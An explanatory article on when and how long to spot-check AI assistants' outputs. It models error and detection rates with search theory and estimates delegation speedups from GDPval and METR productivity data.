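# Spot-checking an AI assistant: when it is rational, and how much checking delegation can bear

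## What does spot-checking an AI assistant involve?

Spot-checking an AI assistant means checking some of its outputs, or some parts of an output, and accepting the rest. The assistant may be a chatbot that drafts a memo, or an agent that carries out a chain of actions, such as searching, opening files and running programs, without a person directing each one. Either way, the person who asked for the work usually stays responsible for it and has to decide how much to check before using it. Factory inspectors and financial auditors faced much the same decision long before AI, and a good part of the theory of spot-checking comes from them.

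Suppose an analyst receives briefs drafted by an AI assistant. Writing a brief herself would take 90 minutes. Checking a draft fully against its sources takes 24 minutes, and repairing an error she finds takes 10. If an error slips through and someone relies on the brief, the error later causes a loss of 600 minutes. These figures are invented, but the situation is common enough. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI and has caught so many problems that she now sets time aside for thorough checks. Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes,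 but that the overview's value depends on the user's skill in evaluating it.

### The quantities involved

An assistant's *error rate* is the share of its outputs, on a given kind of task, that contain an error that matters. If five out of 100 briefs contain such an error, the error rate is 5%. A wrong revenue figure in a brief about an investment counts, but a misplaced comma doesn't. The rate is measured for each kind of task because an assistant's error rate on company briefs is weak evidence of its error rate on case law briefs.

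The *detection rate* is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. If the analyst checked all five faulty briefs and caught the error in four, she would have detected 80% of the errors. The fifth would become an *escaped error*, one that is still in the work when someone uses it. An error in a brief that nobody opened also escapes, and it causes the same loss of 600 minutes.

Two thresholds are easy to confuse. The *break-even error rate* is the rate above which a given check saves more time than it takes. It depends on how long the check takes, how much time an error would waste, and how good the check is, so a two-minute skim and a 24-minute check have different break-even rates on the same pile of briefs. The *tolerable error rate* is the highest error rate the user will accept in unchecked work. The user chooses this rate and can set it lower than the break-even rate, for instance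 if the briefs go to a court.

The analyst has to infer how many briefs are faulty from the ones she checks, and she can go wrong in two ways. *Sampling risk* is the risk that the checked outputs give a wrong picture of the unchecked ones. If five of the 100 briefs are faulty and she draws 20 at random, there is about a 32% chance that she draws none of the faulty ones. She could then check all 20 flawlessly and still conclude that the assistant makes no mistakes. *Nonsampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as overlooking a bad figure or comparing it with an outdated source. Drawing more briefs lowers the sampling risk, but not the risk that a tired reader misses an error.

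Psychologists and engineers who study people working with machines add two terms for the reader's own mistakes. *Over-trust* is the mistaken belief that the error rate is lower than it is. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. They often occur together, but an analyst who could state the error rate correctly might still skim the fortieth brief of the day. A colleague can test whether she does by planting a *seeded error*, a known error put into the work to measure whether reviewers catch it.

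### Three practices under one name

People use "spot-checking" for at least three practices, so a manager who hears that a team spot-checks its AI assistant doesn't yet know what the team does. For example, if the analyst has eight hours for her 100 briefs, she could fully check 20 of them, at 24 minutes each, and send out the other 80 unread. She would miss any errors in those 80, but if she chose the 20 fairly, she would learn something about the error rate across all 100.

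She could also spread the eight hours evenly, at just under five minutes a brief. She would then at least skim every brief, and would probably catch gross failures such as a missing section or the wrong company. But she would miss any error that takes 20 minutes to find, however many briefs she skimmed. If light checks find no problems, that is evidence about shallow errors but little else.

With an agent, the analyst can also check selected steps of its work. Before it writes the brief, an agent runs searches, chooses documents, extracts figures and perhaps does a calculation. She might check which documents it opened and the one calculation the conclusion depends on, without checking the prose. An early mistake spoils all the later work that relies on it, so checking the right step for a few minutes can be as useful as a long read of the final text. But she needs a readable record of the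 steps, and she has to guess well which ones are likely to contain mistakes.

A spot-checker may have many steps to choose from. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to an average of around 10 actions, and sometimes over 100, along with about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts. Users made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A user who reviews only the plan is therefore mostly reviewing her own decisions, while most of the agent's decisions are in the execution.

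### What a check can consist of

The easiest check is to read the output and ask whether it is plausible. This requires only the brief and what the reader already knows, and it catches contradictions and claims the reader recognises as false. It is poor at catching fluently written mistakes. Feigh, in the Kansas Press Association article, cites research showing that people find easily read material more credible, and notes that AI delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a column for internal auditors, recalls accounting firms that published AI-generated material citing sources that turned out not to exist. Human reviewers had missed the invented references, which look real until someone tries to open them.

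Tracing a source means finding the document the assistant cited and confirming that it supports the claim. Hom does this routinely. The work grows with the number of citations and the length of the documents. Tracing exposes fabricated sources, altered quotations and claims that go beyond their evidence, but it cannot reveal important documents that the assistant never cited.

Recomputing a figure is quick if the inputs are at hand. Hom does it herself for any number going into a decision or a report, because language models can get totals, percentages and date arithmetic wrong. Recomputing can't catch a correct sum of the wrong numbers, so the analyst also has to check the inputs against the sources.

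Users can run a test when a computer can check whether the work meets some condition, as it often can with software. Someone has to write the test first, but each run then takes little effort. A test catches only the failures its writer thought of, though, and passing it is only evidence of success. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if a model classified the user as having succeeded, based on the transcript, and there was at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests. Sessions whose users looked like novices met that standard 15% of the time, although 77% of them achieved at least partial success on the looser measure. The gap includes sessions that only partly succeeded and sessions with no hard evidence of success. Even for the verified sessions, Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

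Finally, the analyst can redo the task and compare the results. Redoing a brief takes the full 90 minutes, so delegating it saves no time, but this check finds omissions that the quicker ones mostly miss. A quicker alternative is to give the same task to several AI tools and compare their answers, as Hom sometimes does, but agreement among the tools is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

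How long a check takes depends largely on how much of the original work it repeats, but what it catches depends more on how much evidence it uses from outside the output. Reading for plausibility uses only the reader's memory, tracing uses the cited documents, and redoing the task uses whatever a fresh search finds. The analyst's 24-minute check combines tracing and recomputing. Although it is called a full check, it covers only what the brief says, so it could fail to reveal that the brief omits a relevant source.

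### How much work people now delegate

This matters mostly because, at the companies that use assistants most, they produce far more than anyone can read. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The amount of useful software may not have grown as much, but someone might have to review all the additional code.

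Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's workforce and named human attention as the bottleneck. By August, AI agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. The study also estimated how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineers could not read everything, because a week has only 168 hours, and reading is the least demanding kind of check. Anthropic is an extreme case, and it sells the AI its employees use. Much of the output is presumably also intermediate work that nobody would want to read. Still,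 reading all of it would take even the marketing staff 30% of a 40-hour week.

Individual tasks are getting longer too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

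An agent that can finish a task may not finish it reliably. At its 50% time horizon, an agent fails about half the time, so a user who wants four successes in five has to delegate shorter tasks. Estimates differ on how much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

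AI assistants tend to be weaker at work that is harder to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's latest results, models did better at coding than at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A programmer can often run a test on delegated code, but there is usually no such test for a research plan or a brief, so a person has to check it, which is slow.

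### Check all, some or none

The analyst can check all 100 briefs, none of them, or some of them. Checking them all takes 40 hours, plus 10 minutes for each error she finds, and she still misses the errors she overlooks. Checking none takes no time now, but every faulty brief takes up ten hours later. Checking some falls between the two, and it also requires her to decide how many briefs to check, which ones, how closely, and what to do when one is wrong.

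Hom bases the amount of checking on the stakes. Low-stakes internal work gets a quick check, and anything that feeds into a key decision or a final audit report gets a careful review "every single time". This is sensible, but it ignores the error rate. Under Hom's rule, a user whose assistant errs in one brief in a thousand would check as much as a user whose assistant errs in one in three. A better rule would give the best policy for a given error rate, detection rate and set of costs. The first step is to work out whether checking a single brief is worth 24 minutes of the analyst's time.

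## When is an output worth checking, and how closely?

A full check takes the analyst 24 minutes whether or not the brief contains an error, and it helps only if there is an error and she finds it. She then spends 10 minutes fixing it and avoids a loss of 600 minutes, so finding the error saves her 590 minutes.

Write q for the error rate, s for the detection rate, V for the checking time, R for the repair time and c for the loss from an escaped error. An unchecked brief costs her q·c minutes on average. A checked brief costs V for the check, q·s·R for repairs and q·(1 − s)·c for the errors she misses. The check is worth making if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

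q · s · (c − R) > V

The break-even error rate is therefore V divided by s·(c − R). If the full check finds 99% of errors, the rate is 24 / (0.99 × 590), or about 4.1%. If it finds only 80%, the rate is about 5.1%. Before subtracting the 24 minutes it takes, a full check that finds 99% of errors saves about 195 minutes per brief if the assistant errs in one brief in three, and about 35 seconds if it errs in one in a thousand.

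False alarms add to the time checking takes. If the analyst spent 10 minutes on a needless repair for one in five sound briefs, the break-even rate would rise to 4.4%.

### How long to keep looking

The analyst could check for five or ten minutes rather than 24 or none, so she needs to know how the detection rate grows with time. Search theory, which Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s, has a standard answer.

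The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the chance that a searcher misses an object somewhere in an area. It treats the searcher's path as many short pieces, scattered independently over the area, so the search fails only if every piece misses. If the n pieces together sweep C times the area, the chance that they all miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−C) as n grows. When C = 1, the searcher therefore finds the object only 63% of the time, because some places get swept more than once and others not at all.

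Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied this formula to people checking AI drafts. Let κ be the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. The detection rate after V minutes is then:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is five minutes for the analyst's briefs, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 99% within 24. The formula assumes she is as likely to find a remaining error in the next minute as she was in the first. Koopman (1956) made a similar assumption about lookouts in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treating their separate glimpses as essentially independent trials.

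The best stopping time follows from comparing the next minute's cost with its benefit. After V minutes, the chance that the brief contains an error she hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). She finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R. She should therefore continue as long as q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ is greater than one, and stop when:

q · e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

Call the right-hand side q†. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

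V* = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If q is below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so the analyst shouldn't check at all. In her case q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

At an error rate of 5%, the first minute of checking saves 5.3 minutes on average. The ninth saves 1.1, the tenth 0.9 and the twentieth 0.1. She should stop after 8.9 minutes, when she has found 83% of the errors. Each brief then takes about 14.4 minutes of her time, including repairs and later losses, compared with 24.7 for a full check and 30 for no check.

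| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Briefs with an escaped error after the best check | Total minutes: best check | Total minutes: full check | Total minutes: no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 | 28.5 | 180 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 25.5 | 60 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 14.4 | 24.7 | 30 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 9.5 | 24.3 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 | 24.1 | 6 |
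| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3 | 24.1 | 3 |

At an error rate of 2%, a check of about four minutes is better than no check, but an analyst who considered only full checks would stop checking once the rate fell below 4.1%.

### Faster but not cleaner

With the best check, the share of briefs that go out with an error is the same at every assistant error rate from 30% down to 1%. Lowering the rate from 30% to 1% saves the analyst a lot of time but doesn't reduce the number of errors her readers see.

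This happens because she stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q†, which depends only on κ, c and R. With a worse assistant, that chance starts higher, so she checks for longer before reaching q†. Lijo points out that this is the simplest case of a result in Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) on how to divide effort among several places. The best plan is to skip places where the target is unlikely to be and search the others, leaving the same chance of a miss in each.

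Each tenfold drop in the error rate cuts checking time by κ ln 10 minutes (about 11.5 for the analyst), as long as the rate stays above q†. If an escaped error lost her 6,000 minutes, q† would be under 0.1%. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would then save her as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, even though the first improvement raises a leaderboard accuracy score by ten times as much.

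To get work with fewer errors, the analyst needs either an assistant whose error rate is below q† or a lower q†. The value of q† falls when errors are quicker to find or easier to fix. It also falls when the stakes are higher, because higher stakes justify a longer check. Lijo lists the constant escape rate as an untested prediction, and it has at least two important exceptions.

Checking can't catch some errors, such as the omission of a relevant source. Suppose one error in five is an omission. At an error rate of 10%, omissions go undetected in 2% of briefs, on top of the usual 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, they go undetected in only 1%. A better assistant does reduce undetected errors of this kind, and it may be the only thing that does.

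Repairs can also fail. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who redoes the task when she detects an AI error, and who may get it wrong herself. If only three in four of the analyst's repairs succeeded, 3.4% of her briefs would go out wrong at an error rate of 10%, and 2.1% at 5%.

Huang and colleagues focus mainly on who bears the loss. Their worker decides whether to delegate and how hard to verify by weighing her own gains and losses, which differ from her institution's. Suppose an escaped error loses the firm 600 minutes, of which the analyst bears only 60. Her own q† is then 5/50, or 10%. At an error rate of 5% she would rationally check nothing, which on average loses her three minutes per brief and the firm as a whole 30. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in ability can shift workers abruptly from one way of working to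 another, and that a better AI can lower the quality of some people's work because they delegate too much to it. If staff aren't checking enough, their manager may therefore need to change how much of the loss from escaped errors they bear, since they may already know the error rate.

### The cost of over-trust

Now suppose the analyst bears the full loss but believes the error rate is m times lower than it is. As long as she still checks a little, she stops κ ln m minutes too early, and m times as many errors escape. The extra escapes number (m − 1)·q† per brief and each costs c − R more than a repair would have. Since q†·(c − R) equals κ, the extra loss is κ(m − 1) minutes. Subtracting the time she saved on checking gives the net cost of over-trust:

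κ (m − 1 − ln m)

If an assistant's error rate is 10% but she believes it is 1%, she checks each brief for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of the briefs go out wrong instead of 0.85%. She looks more productive because her working time falls by about 12 minutes per brief, but the errors she misses leave her with a net loss of about 33.5 minutes per brief. The formula also works for under-trust, where m is less than one. If she believed every brief was faulty, she would check each for almost 24 minutes and lose only about seven minutes per brief.

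This asymmetry is a good reason to err on the side of suspicion when the evidence is thin, but small mistakes in estimating the error rate hardly matter. Over-trusting the assistant by a factor of two loses the analyst 1.5 minutes per brief, and under-trusting it by the same factor loses one minute. The analyst needs to know whether the error rate is closer to 1% or 10%, but it makes little difference whether it is 4% or 5%.

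The formula overstates the damage if over-trust makes her stop checking altogether, because checking time can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 5%, an analyst who believed it was 0.5% would skip the check and lose 15.6 minutes per brief. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Lijo proves that over-trust never lengthens the work and never reduces escaped errors, whatever the relation between checking time and detection. He tested this on AI reviewers, which doesn't establish whether people choose their checking time this way.

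### Is it better to have fewer errors or more visible ones?

A developer could halve the error rate in the analyst's briefs or halve the time (κ) she needs to find an error, for instance by linking every figure to the line of the filing it came from. If the error rate starts at 5%, halving it cuts the total time lost per brief from 14.4 minutes to 10.7 but leaves the share of briefs sent out with errors at 0.85%. Halving κ instead cuts the time lost to 9.2 minutes and the share with errors to 0.42%. On these figures, faster verification is the better improvement.

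Fok and Weld (2023) argue for something similar on different grounds in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that the explanations AI systems give for their advice rarely help people make better decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without more information, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding the path herself.

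Most explanations aren't like this. A system that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the words that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The reader learns why the system reached its answer, but if the critic actually hated the film, she still has to read the whole review to find that out.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and they could easily have classified a borderline case differently.

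They also give an example in which an inaccurate AI is still useful. Avery can classify 80% of a set of images correctly, and an AI only 10%. If Avery can tell perfectly when the AI is right, she can accept those answers and do the rest herself, which raises her score to 82%. But the example assumes that verification takes no time or effort. If checking each answer took her a minute, she might reasonably forgo the two extra points.

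With the analyst's figures, improving verifiability by halving κ saves more total time than halving the error rate only when the error rate is above about 2.6%. Below that, she spends too little time checking for a lower κ to save much. Her readers might still prefer the lower κ, since that is the change that reduces the errors they see.

Designers can also easily add features that only seem to help verification. A path through a maze proves that a way through exists, but one wrong path doesn't rule out others. Likewise, Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit wouldn't help a user who wants to know which of three exits is nearest. She would need to see the shortest path to each. A brief that names one of three companies as the best investment has the same problem if it cites evidence only for that company.

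In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some got the whole document, some got relevant passages from it, and some got an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made people faster than the whole document did, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. For complex questions, the study suggests sending people to the full source. A developer who measures only how quickly users finish checking can't tell whether a feature helps them find errors or just leads them to stop looking for them.

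### If the search can be finished

If a brief has nine figures and the analyst can compare each with a filing, she has no errors left to find once she has compared all nine. The exponential formula seems wrong for this case because it implies that she will miss some errors however long she looks.

The Coast Guard's guide also describes a searcher who never covers the same ground twice and never misses an object within range. This searcher's detection rate rises in a straight line to 100%. Suppose the analyst checks a brief this way in ten minutes, so that finding an error still takes five minutes on average. Each minute of checking is then equally valuable, so she should either check the whole brief or not start. The break-even error rate is 10/590, or about 1.7%.

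In this case, a more accurate assistant can lead to more errors in the finished briefs. At an error rate of 1.8%, the analyst checks everything and no errors escape. At 1.6%, she checks nothing, and 1.6% of her briefs go out wrong. She is still better off, because her average total loss falls from 10.2 minutes to 9.6, but a client who receives the briefs might not consider this an improvement.

Real checking probably falls between the two curves. Koopman thought this was true of searches at sea, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) likewise treats random and systematic search as lower and upper bounds on factory inspectors' performance. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) found that students inspecting circuit boards searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans.

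But reading in order isn't enough to reach the upper bound. By the Coast Guard's calculations, a searcher who passes over every spot four times, with only a one-in-four chance of noticing the object each time, finds it 68% of the time. Searching at random with the same effort would find it 63% of the time. A reader who works through a brief line by line but often fails to notice a misleading sentence will perform more like the random searcher. The straight line suits checks with a clear answer, such as matching a figure to a filing, and the exponential curve suits checks that take judgment.

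Errors also differ in how hard they are to find, which can make a long check look more thorough than it is. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, considered a reader who catches 90% of misprints on each reading. If all misprints are equally easy to spot, one in 10,000 survives four readings. If some are easier than others and 90% is only the average, about 22 in 10,000 can survive, because the ones left after each reading are mostly the hard ones. Similarly, if half of the errors the analyst is looking for take two minutes to find on average and the other half take eight, she has missed about 2.5% of them after 24 minutes, compared with 0.8% if all were equally hard to find.

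De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, judged the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but noted "definite drawbacks" in others. He also worked out the best plan for other curves. When Lijo tried two alternative curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changed as the assistant improved. The figures of 8.9 minutes and 0.85% are therefore much less certain than the advice to check longer when the error rate or the stakes go up.

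### If a brief contains several errors

So far, each brief has contained at most one error that matters, and the analyst has checked for a fixed time even after finding it. If there is only one, she should stop as soon as she finds it. This slightly changes when she should stop checking a brief that looks clean, because each minute she finds nothing makes the brief more likely to be sound. Lijo calculates that the escape rate is then 0.84% at an error rate of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. The escape rate is now very slightly higher with a better assistant, but not by enough to matter in practice.

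Whether errors come in clusters matters much more. Ferguson's *A Poisson Fishing Model* (1994) treats the problem as deciding when to leave a lake with an unknown number of fish. If errors are scattered independently across briefs, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the analyst learns nothing from finding one about how many are left. The analyst can then fix the best stopping time in advance, using the same formula as before with the average number of errors per brief in place of q. Ferguson and Hardwick had proved a similar result for proofreading, where the best number of readings doesn't depend on how many misprints turn up.

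An assistant that misreads one table in a filing will probably get several figures wrong, so finding one error is a reason to look harder for others. Suppose about 4% of briefs contain errors, the faulty ones average 1.26 errors each, and each missed error wastes 600 minutes. Under the clustered distribution that Ferguson describes, an analyst who has found nothing after five minutes should expect 0.014 remaining errors in the brief. If she has found one, she should expect 0.15, or 11 times as many. Checking only while another minute is expected to save at least a minute, she would stop after about seven minutes if she had found nothing, but after about 19 if she had found an error.

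### If the loss is uncertain

The analyst will rarely know that an escaped error wastes 600 minutes. To minimise the average time lost to checking and errors, she needs only a rough estimate of the average loss from an escaped error. The best checking time depends on the error rate q and the net loss c − R only through their product, so underestimating either by a given factor has the same effect. She loses 1.5 minutes per brief if her estimate is off by a factor of two, and as much as 33.5 if it is off by a factor of ten.

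The formula also counts each minute of checking as one minute lost. If her checking displaces work worth twice as much, q† roughly doubles, and the best check at an error rate of 5% shrinks to about five minutes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that expert reviewers will generally be in this position, because their number can't grow as fast as the output they must verify.

The average loss from an escaped error is hardest to estimate when most errors do little harm and a few are disastrous. Suppose 99 out of 100 escaped errors waste an hour each, and the other does damage equivalent to 900 hours of work because it loses the firm a client. The average loss is still about 600 minutes. But an analyst who looked back over 50 escaped errors would have a 60% chance of seeing no disastrous ones. She would then estimate the average loss at 60 minutes and conclude that an assistant with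 a 5% error rate needed no checking.

If the worst outcomes are so large that she can't put a meaningful average on the loss, she can't use the formula. She can instead decide what share of briefs may go out with an error and check each brief long enough to meet that limit. To cut the error rate from 5% to one escaped error in 1,000 briefs, she would check each one for 5 ln(50), or about 19.6 minutes. She would choose the same checking time if an escaped error lost her 5,010 minutes, so she can ask whether avoiding one is worth about 84 hours of work.

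## When does delegating with checks beat doing the work yourself?

Knowing how long to check a draft doesn't tell the analyst whether to ask for one, since she could write the brief herself in 90 minutes. The comparison needs two more figures. Suppose she takes six minutes to write the instructions for a brief, and 2% of the briefs she writes herself contain an error that matters. If the assistant errs in 5% of briefs, her three options look like this:

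| Option | Working time (minutes) | Average later loss (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it herself | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Delegate, with the best check | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.4 |
| Delegate, no check | 6 | 30 | 36 |

Delegating with checks wins by a wide margin, partly because she can repair a faulty draft in ten minutes. Even if she had to rewrite every faulty draft she caught, delegating with checks would beat writing by hand until about 68% of drafts were faulty. Delegating without checks would beat writing by hand only until 16% were faulty.

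Doing the work yourself is better when the task is short. If the analyst could write a brief in eight minutes, and the instructions, checks and losses stayed the same, she would do slightly better to write it herself than to delegate it.

### The cap on speedup

Suppose the firm requires the full 24-minute check on every brief. Even a flawless assistant then takes up 30 minutes of the analyst's time, six for instructions and 24 for checking, so she can't work more than three times as fast as she does by hand. Write H for the time the task takes by hand, P for the time spent specifying it, L for the time spent waiting and V for the checking time, as before. Then:

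speedup ≤ H / (P + L + V)

Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, which holds that the part of a program that can't run faster limits the speedup of the whole. Repairs take extra time, which lowers the speedup further below the cap.

Waiting time counts against delegation only if the analyst can't do anything else in the meantime. She loses little if an agent runs for an hour while she works on another brief, but if she sits and watches it, the task takes her 90 minutes in total and she saves nothing.

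A more accurate assistant can save her time because she has fewer errors to repair and can justify a shorter check. At an error rate of 5%, the best check takes 8.9 minutes and the cap is about six. Below an error rate of 0.85%, she can stop checking, and the cap rises to 15. But if the firm insists on a 24-minute check of every brief, a more accurate assistant only saves her repair time, and the cap stays at three.

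### Reviewing every output

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has enough timing data to work out a cap for real tasks. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's deliverable with a human expert's without knowing which was which. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess a deliverable.

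The paper then considers an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. If M is the time the AI takes to produce the draft and w is the share of drafts she accepts, the average time is:

M + V + (1 − w) · H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its draft 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes checking each draft and 404 minutes redoing each of the 61% that fail, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as an unaided expert, whereas GPT-5's drafting alone was 90 times as fast.

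Delegation saves time in this workflow only if the acceptance rate w is greater than (M + V)/H, which is about 28%. The older GPT-4o had an acceptance rate of 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their unaided speed.

The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. Her average time is then (M + V)/w, so the speedup is the cap multiplied by the acceptance rate. For GPT-5, the speedup is 1.39. The calculation assumes each draft has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think it underestimates the speedup, because a professional would improve her instructions and get faster at reviewing. But it could instead overestimate the speedup, since a model that has failed a task once may well fail it again.

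GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and later ones do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the share of tasks on which several newer models beat or tied the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GPT-5's 39% as wins, but CoinGeek reported 38.8% for wins and draws together, so the 39% probably includes ties and is comparable to the newer figures. The speedups below for the newer models assume that drafting and reviewing take as long as with GPT-5.

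| Model | Share of drafts accepted | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An acceptance rate of 80% makes the expert about 2.1 times as fast. At GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, halving the review time would raise the one-try speedup to 3.4, almost as much as a perfect model would.

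These rates date from April 2026, and newer models have come out since. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA, which rates models on a chess-style Elo scale. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points, which on the usual scale means it would win about 81% of their contests. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the ranking, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no GDPval score. Elo scores can't go into the formula because they don't measure how often an expert would accept the work. But even if experts accepted everything the newest models produced, the speedup couldn't exceed 3.6 while each review took 109 minutes.

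The formula probably overstates the work needed after a failed draft. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An expert could fix many of these drafts without starting again. Lijo therefore gives a range for GPT-5, from 1.12 if every failed draft needs a full redo to 3.56 if fixing failed drafts takes no time. For GPT-5.5, the range would be 2.3 to 3.6.

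The formula also omits review of the human's work. If a supervisor would spend 109 minutes reviewing an expert's deliverable anyway, the unaided workflow takes 513 minutes and the cap rises to 4.5.

Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It leaves out the time spent writing instructions, although GDPval's prompts are detailed and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to less than half their length. If instructions took 30 minutes, the cap would fall to 2.8. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, but GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Finally, it doesn't count the harm done by errors that the reviewer misses.

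### Timing people at work

GDPval's speedups are calculations, since nobody timed an expert using the drafts. METR, the evaluation group that tracks time horizons, timed software developers working with and without AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of METR's first trial, from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

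The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

Lijo reproduced that result from METR's public data and found it fairly fragile. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, and a method better suited to a sample of 16 people gave an interval that just included zero. The 19% is for a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so we can't tell from the data how often AI helped. It could be anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

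The trial also recorded how long developers spent fixing their code after another person reviewed it, which is a rough measure of the errors they had missed. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they weren't, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the remaining sample probably understates the benefit. METR considers the results unreliable for this reason, but they point towards a speedup. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, according to Lijo, although there were only nine of them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer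 productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

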